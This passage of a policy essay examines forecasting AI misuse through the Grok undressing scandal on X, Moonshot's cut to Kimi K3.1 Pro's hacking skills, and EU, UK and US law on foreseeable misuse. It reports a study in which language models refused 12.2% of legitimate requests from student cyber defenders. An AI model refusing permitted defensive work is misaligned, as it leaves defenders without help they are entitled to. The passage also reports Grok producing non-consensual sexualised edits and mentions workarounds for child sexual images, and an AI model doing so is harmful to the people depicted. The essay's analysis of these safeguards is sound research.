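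A new channel doesn't reliably predict serious misuse either. OpenAI's video model Sora has its own social app, and Gold mentions that researchers found videos there of apparent minors in sexualised clothing or positions, but the reported harm was much smaller than on X. Grok had both a missing safeguard and a public channel. That combination may be what matters, but this is only a guess to test on future launches, because the cases are few and were chosen by people who already know the results. ElevenLabs also counts against it, because trolls spread its clips through 4chan even though the company had no channel of its own.

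Some warning signs look like false alarms because the developer acted on them. MyHeritage left speech out of Deep Nostalgia, its tool for animating faces in old photos. If that decision prevented abuse, the product will be counted as harmless and its warning signs as false alarms. If a developer fixes every product that shows a particular sign, the false-alarm rate will be so high that the sign looks worthless.

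A count of the harmful requests that a product has fulfilled probably gives the fewest false alarms, because these are the misuse itself while it is still small. However, the AI-detection company Copyleaks found that the trend on X may have started with adult performers who asked Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves as advertising, so an early rise in bikini requests could have been largely consensual. X could have identified consensual requests by checking whether the person making the request had also posted the photograph. Outsiders could have counted the public replies from May 2025 onwards, much as Genevieve Oh did the following January, but only xAI could have counted requests in private chats.

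## When a forecast changes the product, and when it does not

Counting harmful requests changes a product only if someone sees the count, has the power to hold back the feature, and believes that waiting is worth the lost time or customers. MyHeritage had such a person and launched Deep Nostalgia without speech. xAI had more specific warnings about Grok and launched the edit option anyway.

Money may explain part of the difference, because a company doesn't pay for most of the harm its product does. If it considers only its own accounts, it will hold a feature back when

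chance of a scandal × cost of the scandal to the company > gain from launching now

Suppose that launching now is worth $10 million to a company, the chance of a scandal is 30%, and a scandal would cost the company $20 million and its victims $100 million. The company's expected loss is $6 million, which is less than the $10 million gain, so it launches. If it also counted the victims' losses, the expected loss would be $36 million and it would wait. A higher forecast might not stop a company that counts only its own losses, because even at a 45% chance of scandal it would expect to lose $9 million, still less than it gains.

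A cheap safeguard is easier to justify. If a filter costs $1 million and halves the 30% chance, it saves the company $3 million, so even a company that cared nothing for victims should install it. If a company leaves out such a filter, perhaps nobody with the power to order it has thought about it, or somebody believes the product is worth more without it. There is some evidence for both at xAI.

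### Who could have stopped the launch

X's safety staff had warned their own managers but struggled to find out whom to contact at xAI. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so it may not have been responsible for bikini pictures.

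Two people would be enough if they could stop a launch, but it is unclear whether anyone below Musk at xAI could. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, led both research and safety until he left in February 2026, according to Nolan (2026). He therefore had to weigh safety warnings against the progress of his own research.

To write a system card, a developer has to list the abuses it expects, and outsiders can then ask about any that are missing. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). At a summit in Seoul the year before, the company had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and inappropriate uses. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI gave no details of the results.

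Sexual content was also partly a product decision. xAI at first told several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's work, so that the chatbot would not learn to make it. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that this had changed by the summer of 2025. Musk was promoting a new measure of success, "user active seconds", which recorded how long people spent talking to Grok. A manager who wanted Grok to draw invented adults in lingerie might not have stopped because of a warning about sexual pictures. But a model that can draw those pictures can also edit a real woman's photograph in the same way, unless something checks the upload.

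### Growth during the scandal

Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January 2026 than on the same days of December, according to figures Siddiqui and colleagues cite from the research firm Sensor Tower. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the network's history, though Conger and colleagues note that he did not mention the images. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) reports that Grok's estimated share of the US market rose from 1.9% in January 2025 to 14% in December and 17.8% in January 2026.

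The undressing can't explain most of that growth, since Grok gained 12.1 of the 15.9 percentage points before January. Musk was also advertising a new model, and the news coverage introduced Grok to people who had never used it. But the scandal evidently didn't drive away enough users to stop the growth. In the inequality above, its cost to xAI may have been small, before any fines or damages.

### What the late restrictions achieved

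In January Musk said that Grok would "refuse to produce anything illegal" and that he was not aware of any naked underage images it had made. He added that if hostile prompts made it do something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately". The law on such pictures varies by country, but the response was not immediate. Journalists had reported users undressing women with Grok in May 2025, and X did not announce a ban on such edits until 14 January 2026, two weeks after the surge began. Many of the requests were also too straightforward to count as hostile prompts.

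The restrictions worked on X itself. Around the end of December, about half of the pictures that AI Forensics sampled from Grok's public account showed people in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10% (*AI-Generated Image Abuse*, 2026). Conger and colleagues reported that the paywall had also greatly reduced the total number of images, so the number of revealing pictures must have fallen by more than their share did.

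It is harder to tell which restriction caused the fall. Much of it had happened by the day X announced its ban, so the company may have tightened its filters earlier without saying so. The paywall would have reduced the number of pictures, but it would have changed their content only if paying users asked for different things.

If Grok's account had worked this way from 29 December, it would have posted roughly two million fewer revealing pictures by 8 January, assuming the late-December share held throughout. xAI could have known before the scandal that such a restriction was possible, because ChatGPT had been refusing similar prompts since at least August 2024.

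The Centre for Information Resilience, a non-profit that investigates online abuse, collected 1,625 requests for abusive images in one hour on 7 January, before the paywall, so the sample can't show the effect of the restrictions. About 72% of the requests concerned women, and 98% of those were sexualised, compared with 66% of the requests about men. The analysts had searched by keyword, so these percentages apply only to the abuse they were looking for, not to everything people asked of Grok.

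On 9 January, the day X introduced the paywall, the analysts also checked what people could still do. Anyone could make nudified images on Grok's website without logging in, and within 15 minutes the analysts had found two workarounds that people were using to create sexual images of children. They did not measure how many people used the workarounds.

Ten days later, AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority (Euronews, 2026). Some of those may have involved invented adults, whom xAI allowed users to undress. But Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still use the app to put real people into bikinis, because X had promised to block this only where it was illegal.

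Even the failed attempts in the Reuters reporters' test are weak evidence that Grok had a safeguard. Grok did not produce the requested image for 24 of their 98 prompts, but The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* reports that Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven cases. In others, it returned an error, did not respond or drew somebody else.

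xAI advertised new safety jobs after the scandal, including one for building software to detect abuse.

### What Moonshot's cuts bought

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, and published a rare measurement of what a safeguard had removed. Moonshot had noticed that its model got steadily better at attacking software during training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks the model practised later. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

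Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. In each task, the model had three attempts to write a working attack on a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for two other models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
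| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but removed only a sixth of its improvement over K3. They would make little difference to an attacker with several flaws to choose from. If he needed only one of two attacks to work, and their chances of success were independent, he would succeed 96% of the time with the released model and 99% of the time with the model before the cuts.

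TechInformed reported that British and American government testers had already judged K3 able to attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once someone directed it and gave it initial access. The testers used a different test, but a model that solves 81% of Moonshot's tasks is probably at least as dangerous as one that solves a third of them.

Moonshot's stated aim was the more modest one of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). The cuts served that aim, because without them K3.1 Pro would have overtaken DeepSeek's open model. An attacker who can already run DeepSeek's model gains little from Kimi. But if every developer is content to stay just behind the leader, the skill available to attackers will keep rising.

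Moonshot also pointed out that Kimi K3.1 Pro was weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. This comparison is less reassuring, because Moonshot can't ban an attacker who has downloaded Kimi, and the attacker might try to train the missing skill back in.

The cuts do not seem to have made the model much worse for ordinary programming. In Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the released model scores 65.7% on a test of coding agents, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 66.4%. Neither score is for the uncut version, so the exact loss is unknown. The cuts also hurt defenders, who write test attacks to find out which flaws are serious. Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations secure old software that nobody else examines.

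### Refusing the wrong people

In a competition for American college students, teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests that the student defenders made to language models. The models refused 291 of them (12.2%), counting vague answers that avoided the useful details. They refused 43.8% of requests about *system hardening*, which means closing a computer's weak points before anyone attacks them.

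Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other requests. Students who said they were authorised defenders were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for those who didn't. When the researchers removed those statements from these students' refused requests and tried again, the group's overall refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

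This looks perverse, but there was some reason for suspicion, since the espionage group that used Claude Code in 2025 made the same kind of claim. Identity checks, such as OpenAI's for security workers, avoid relying on the user's word.

The three models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The study also contains no malicious requests, so it can't show how much crime the same safeguards had prevented. A developer would need to know that to judge whether the refusals were justified.

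The evidence of losses to disabled people and artists consists mostly of individual cases, such as the young patient whom a spoken consent check would exclude and the film-makers who waited about five months for DALL·E 2 to accept photographs of real faces. These losses are real, but nobody seems to have counted how many people suffer them.

### Where determined abusers go

Safeguards may also push abusers towards products that have none. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for this effect after MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025, a week after the US House passed a bill against sexual deepfakes. They followed three other websites and estimated how many posts about fakes to expect on each from activity in its other pornography sections.

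The fakes section of one site received 737 more posts a week than expected, and a request board on 4chan received about 3,300 more. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86% asked for sexual fakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

People moving from MrDeepFakes can't account for most of this increase unless they began posting far more than before. That forum averaged about 134 posts a week over its seven years (48,734 in total), less than a fifth of the increase on the first site alone. Activity on that site also began to rise before the vote. Better image generators may have increased the number of fakes without affecting the sections used for comparison. The closure didn't end the trade, but the study can't show how much of the later activity resulted from the closure.

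Members of such a forum are also more committed than someone who tried Grok because of Musk's joke, so their behaviour is a poor guide to whether casual abusers would look for another tool.

### Checks that cost little

More than half of the Grok requests that the Centre for Information Resilience collected used similar or repeated wording whose only purpose was to undress or degrade someone. The Centre argued that X could block these phrases without hindering other users much. Genevieve Oh counted 6,700 images an hour, and at that rate, stopping half would have prevented about 80,000 a day.

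That estimate is probably too high. The sample came from a keyword search, so the requests in it were bound to resemble one another, and users would soon have changed their wording. But even a filter that worked for two days would have given xAI time to build a better one.

A keyword filter on a coding assistant would block many honest defenders, and more sophisticated safeguards can block them too. Campbell and colleagues could predict models' refusals much better from the overall meaning of a request than from its keywords, which suggests that the models refused requests because they resembled harmful ones. Before launch, a developer could run a set of known honest requests through each safeguard and publish the share it blocks, alongside the share of harmful requests it stops.

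## What the law requires developers to foresee

Most of the forecasts and tests described so far were voluntary. Some laws now require forecasts, and others let victims claim damages from a company that should have expected the harm. *Foreseeable misuse* is a use that the maker did not intend but should have expected. For example, people stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a manufacturer whose chair collapses under someone standing on it can't defend itself simply by saying that the chair was made for sitting.

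The usual standard is what a reasonable maker would have expected, so a company can't excuse itself by saying it never considered how its product might be misused. A misuse can be foreseeable without being likely, and a court can decide that a company should have foreseen it even if nobody could have predicted how often it would happen. Judges and juries also know that the misuse did happen, which exposes them to hindsight bias.

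The main rules differ in whom they bind and in who has to prove what.

| Law | Who must look ahead | When | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | makers of AI for sensitive purposes, such as hiring | before sale and during use | the maker must document that it complies |
| EU AI Act, nudification ban | companies that put AI systems on the EU market | before sale and during use | the authority must show that the system was meant for this abuse, or that the abuse was foreseeable and the safeguards inadequate |
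| EU Digital Services Act | platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | every year, and before some launches | the European Commission must show that the assessment or the countermeasures fell short |
| UK Online Safety Act | search engines and services where users share content | before a significant change | the regulator must show that the assessment was missing or inadequate |
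| US product liability | makers of products | no set time | the victim must show that the design caused the injury and, in many states, that a safer design was available |

### What the AI Act leaves out

The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. It defines this as use outside a system's intended purpose "which may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". The high-risk list covers purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, so it usually leaves out voice cloners, photo editors, face animators and coding assistants. The EU has also postponed these duties. For AI safety components in regulated products, they now begin on 2 August 2028, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

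Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". This duty covers the models behind the leading coding assistants, and the risks can include large-scale cyberattacks. However, the threshold for "systemic" is high, and the breaches of 14 companies by a beginner using Claude and Codex might not meet it.

### The ban on nudification tools

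The law that postponed the high-risk duties also bans nudification tools from 2 December 2026. The Commission's November 2025 proposal didn't include the ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added it in March 2026, two months after the surge on X.

The text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bars companies from selling a system intended to make realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. It also bars them from selling a general-purpose editor if such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the editor lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures". A parallel rule covers sexual abuse material involving children.

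This makes a forecast of misuse part of the definition of an illegal product. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art, "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of abuse, and allow for foreseeable ways around them. An authority can therefore compare a product with its rivals, as The Guardian did with Grok and ChatGPT.

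Yet the ban would probably have missed many of the pictures in the Grok scandal. The preamble limits intimate parts to areas such as the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and it excludes partly nude pictures that don't reveal them. The ban would have covered Grok Imagine's nude pictures of Taylor Swift, but generally not an edit that put a stranger in an ordinary bikini. Under the preamble, the ban also doesn't affect apps for trying on clothes. A wider ban would have had to use consent to distinguish those apps from abuse.

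The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, it is the lower of the two, as Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The operator of a nudification site with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most €140,000, which it might treat as a cost of doing business.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification sites. The ban was one day old, so it was too early to judge its effect. In June, a national regulator had said it was still unclear how the authorities would divide the work of enforcement, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*.

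According to *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, the European Commission began by requesting information from companies that lead customers to nudification tools, including Apple and Google for their app stores, Google Search and Meta. The Commission is also inviting comments until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines about what the ban covers.

### X's risk reports

Among EU laws, the Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring developers to forecast misuse. Very large platforms must assess their risks every year and before "deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. X's "edit image" option seems a strong candidate for such a pre-launch assessment.

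Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. She examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok for a forthcoming study and concluded that X should have included Grok, even if it was another company's product, because it was either part of X's service or a related system. She also found that the reports treated the protection of minors mostly as checking users' ages. Age checks would do little for a teenager whose photograph an adult had edited.

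The annual reports do not show whether X broke the duty to assess risks before launch, because X may have assessed the edit option in a separate document. The Commission opened an investigation on 26 January 2026, and Vergnolle was still waiting for its outcome on 3 December. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine X up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

The investigation can cover Grok because X built the chatbot into a very large platform. A standalone nudification app may fall outside the Digital Services Act altogether, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*.

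### Ofcom's investigation

Britain's Online Safety Act requires a new risk assessment before "any significant change" to a service's design or operation. The duty to assess the risk of illegal content had been in force for nine months when X added its edit option. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026) says Ofcom, the communications regulator, is examining whether X failed to assess that risk before it introduced or modified Grok.

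Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened its investigation a week later. In February it announced a test of X and Grok from its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). On 14 October it narrowed the case to illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that it had found that unverified accounts could, in certain circumstances, still see pornography behind X's age gates. X fixed the fault immediately, so Ofcom stopped investigating the duties that concern children's access to harmful material and made no finding on them.

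The rest of the case was still open at that update, and Ofcom had not issued provisional findings. It said it would give another update before the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

xAI largely escaped the investigation because of how the Act defines a regulated service. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the Act covers services where users share content, search services and services that publish pornography. An image that a chatbot makes in a private conversation, without searching the internet, is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic or users can share it with one another on the service. Even then, the duty for pornography is to check users' ages, so Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. The same model could therefore make the same picture on X and on Grok's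 own website, and only X would have had to assess the risk in advance.

### Liability in the United States

No general federal law in the United States requires an AI developer to write a misuse forecast before launch. The pressure comes mainly from the possibility of paying damages later. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test of carelessness in 1947. A defendant is negligent if it leaves out a precaution when

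cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

In the hypothetical launch from the previous section, the filter would cost $1 million and cut the victims' expected loss from $30 million to $15 million, so leaving it out would be negligent. Liability is meant to make the company take those losses into account.

Product liability concerns the design itself. In California, a product can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used "in an intended or reasonably foreseeable manner". It can also be defective if the victim shows that the design caused the injury and the maker fails to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design was available. Evidence that a competitor's product refused the same prompt would help to show this. A foreseeable crime by someone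 else does not automatically excuse the maker.

Before suing a developer, though, a victim has to know whose product was used. Deborah Del Mastro, the mother in the fake kidnapping, would have to identify the software behind the call. By contrast, a woman who finds an altered picture under her own post can see that Grok's account published it.

She may face other obstacles. American courts have not always treated software as a product, although a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI in 2025. A company can also invoke Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, and the victim's best reply is that Grok made the picture itself.

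The Take It Down Act of 2025 applies once an image has been published. It makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process, four months after the surge on X. At the rate Genevieve Oh measured, Grok's account would have posted more than 320,000 suggestive or nudifying images in 48 hours. Many would not count as "intimate" under the Act, which, like the European ban, covers nudity and sexual conduct.

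### The cases against xAI

A proposed class action by women whom Grok depicted in sexual situations is going ahead in California after a federal judge declined to pause it or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Another proposed class action alleges that xAI used Grok's abusive pictures to train it further (Law360, *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*).

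Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI on 18 November 2026, alleging that Grok removed her hijab in pictures and posted images of her in bikinis and lingerie at strangers' request. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she also alleges that after she reported the pictures, X at first hid them only from her. Virginia and Oregon sued the same month. None of these allegations has been proved.

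In July, xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon reported in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026). The suit fits Musk's position that the user is responsible. But a court can hold both the user and the developer responsible, so winning this case would not clear xAI in the other cases.

xAI is also fighting a Minnesota law that has banned nudification apps and websites since 1 August, with fines of up to $500,000 (TechSpot, *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*, 2026). A federal judge refused to block the law on 4 September, even though the US Justice Department had sided with the company (Raw Story, *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law*, 2026).

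### Better forecasts or more documents?

Supporters of compulsory assessments can argue that a written forecast gives a regulator something to check. On 3 December, for example, the European Commission criticised Meta's assessments of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the severity and probability of the risk, or looked closely enough at tactics such as AI-made endorsements by public figures. In November it had made a similar preliminary finding about TikTok's assessment of its recommendation system, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

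*Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* (2026), by the law firm CMS, advises every business under the Online Safety Act to make sure its risk assessment covers generative AI and chatbots.

The Meta case is also the best evidence that a company may have identified a risk without dealing with it. The Commission says that Meta identified the risk of scam advertisements, and that this risk stayed largely unchanged through the first four annual reports. The findings are preliminary and Meta can still contest them. X's reports had a different fault, which was that the company chose what to assess and then rated its own risks. It rated its risk of spreading child sexual abuse material as low.

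Fines could change this if companies expect to pay them. In the hypothetical launch, the company expected to lose $6 million from a scandal and gain $10 million from launching. If a scandal also brought a 20% chance of a $100 million fine, the expected loss would double to $12 million, and the company would wait. At a 10% chance, the expected loss would be $9 million, and it would still launch. More than ten months after the Commission and Ofcom opened their Grok cases, neither is known to have fined X over Grok, so a company might reasonably assume the lower chance.

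American liability can even discourage companies from predicting abuse. An internal memo that predicts it may become evidence that the company knew of the risk, as the warnings by X's safety staff might, so a cautious lawyer may prefer that nobody writes one. The European and British duties partly correct this by making it a breach not to assess the risks. But a company that fears a court will read its assessment has good reason to write it vaguely.

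So far these duties seem to have produced more documents than useful forecasts. That judgement relies on a few cases, which regulators presumably chose because they looked bad. The clearest improvement on record came when X repaired its age gates, after Ofcom had examined how the product worked.

Regulators could make the risk assessments easier to test by requiring numerical estimates, because X could have called the risk "low" whether it expected ten or ten thousand cases of users undressing people in photos. Before launching a photo editor, a platform would estimate the number of confirmed cases in the first three months, and the regulator would compare that estimate with the platform's logs.
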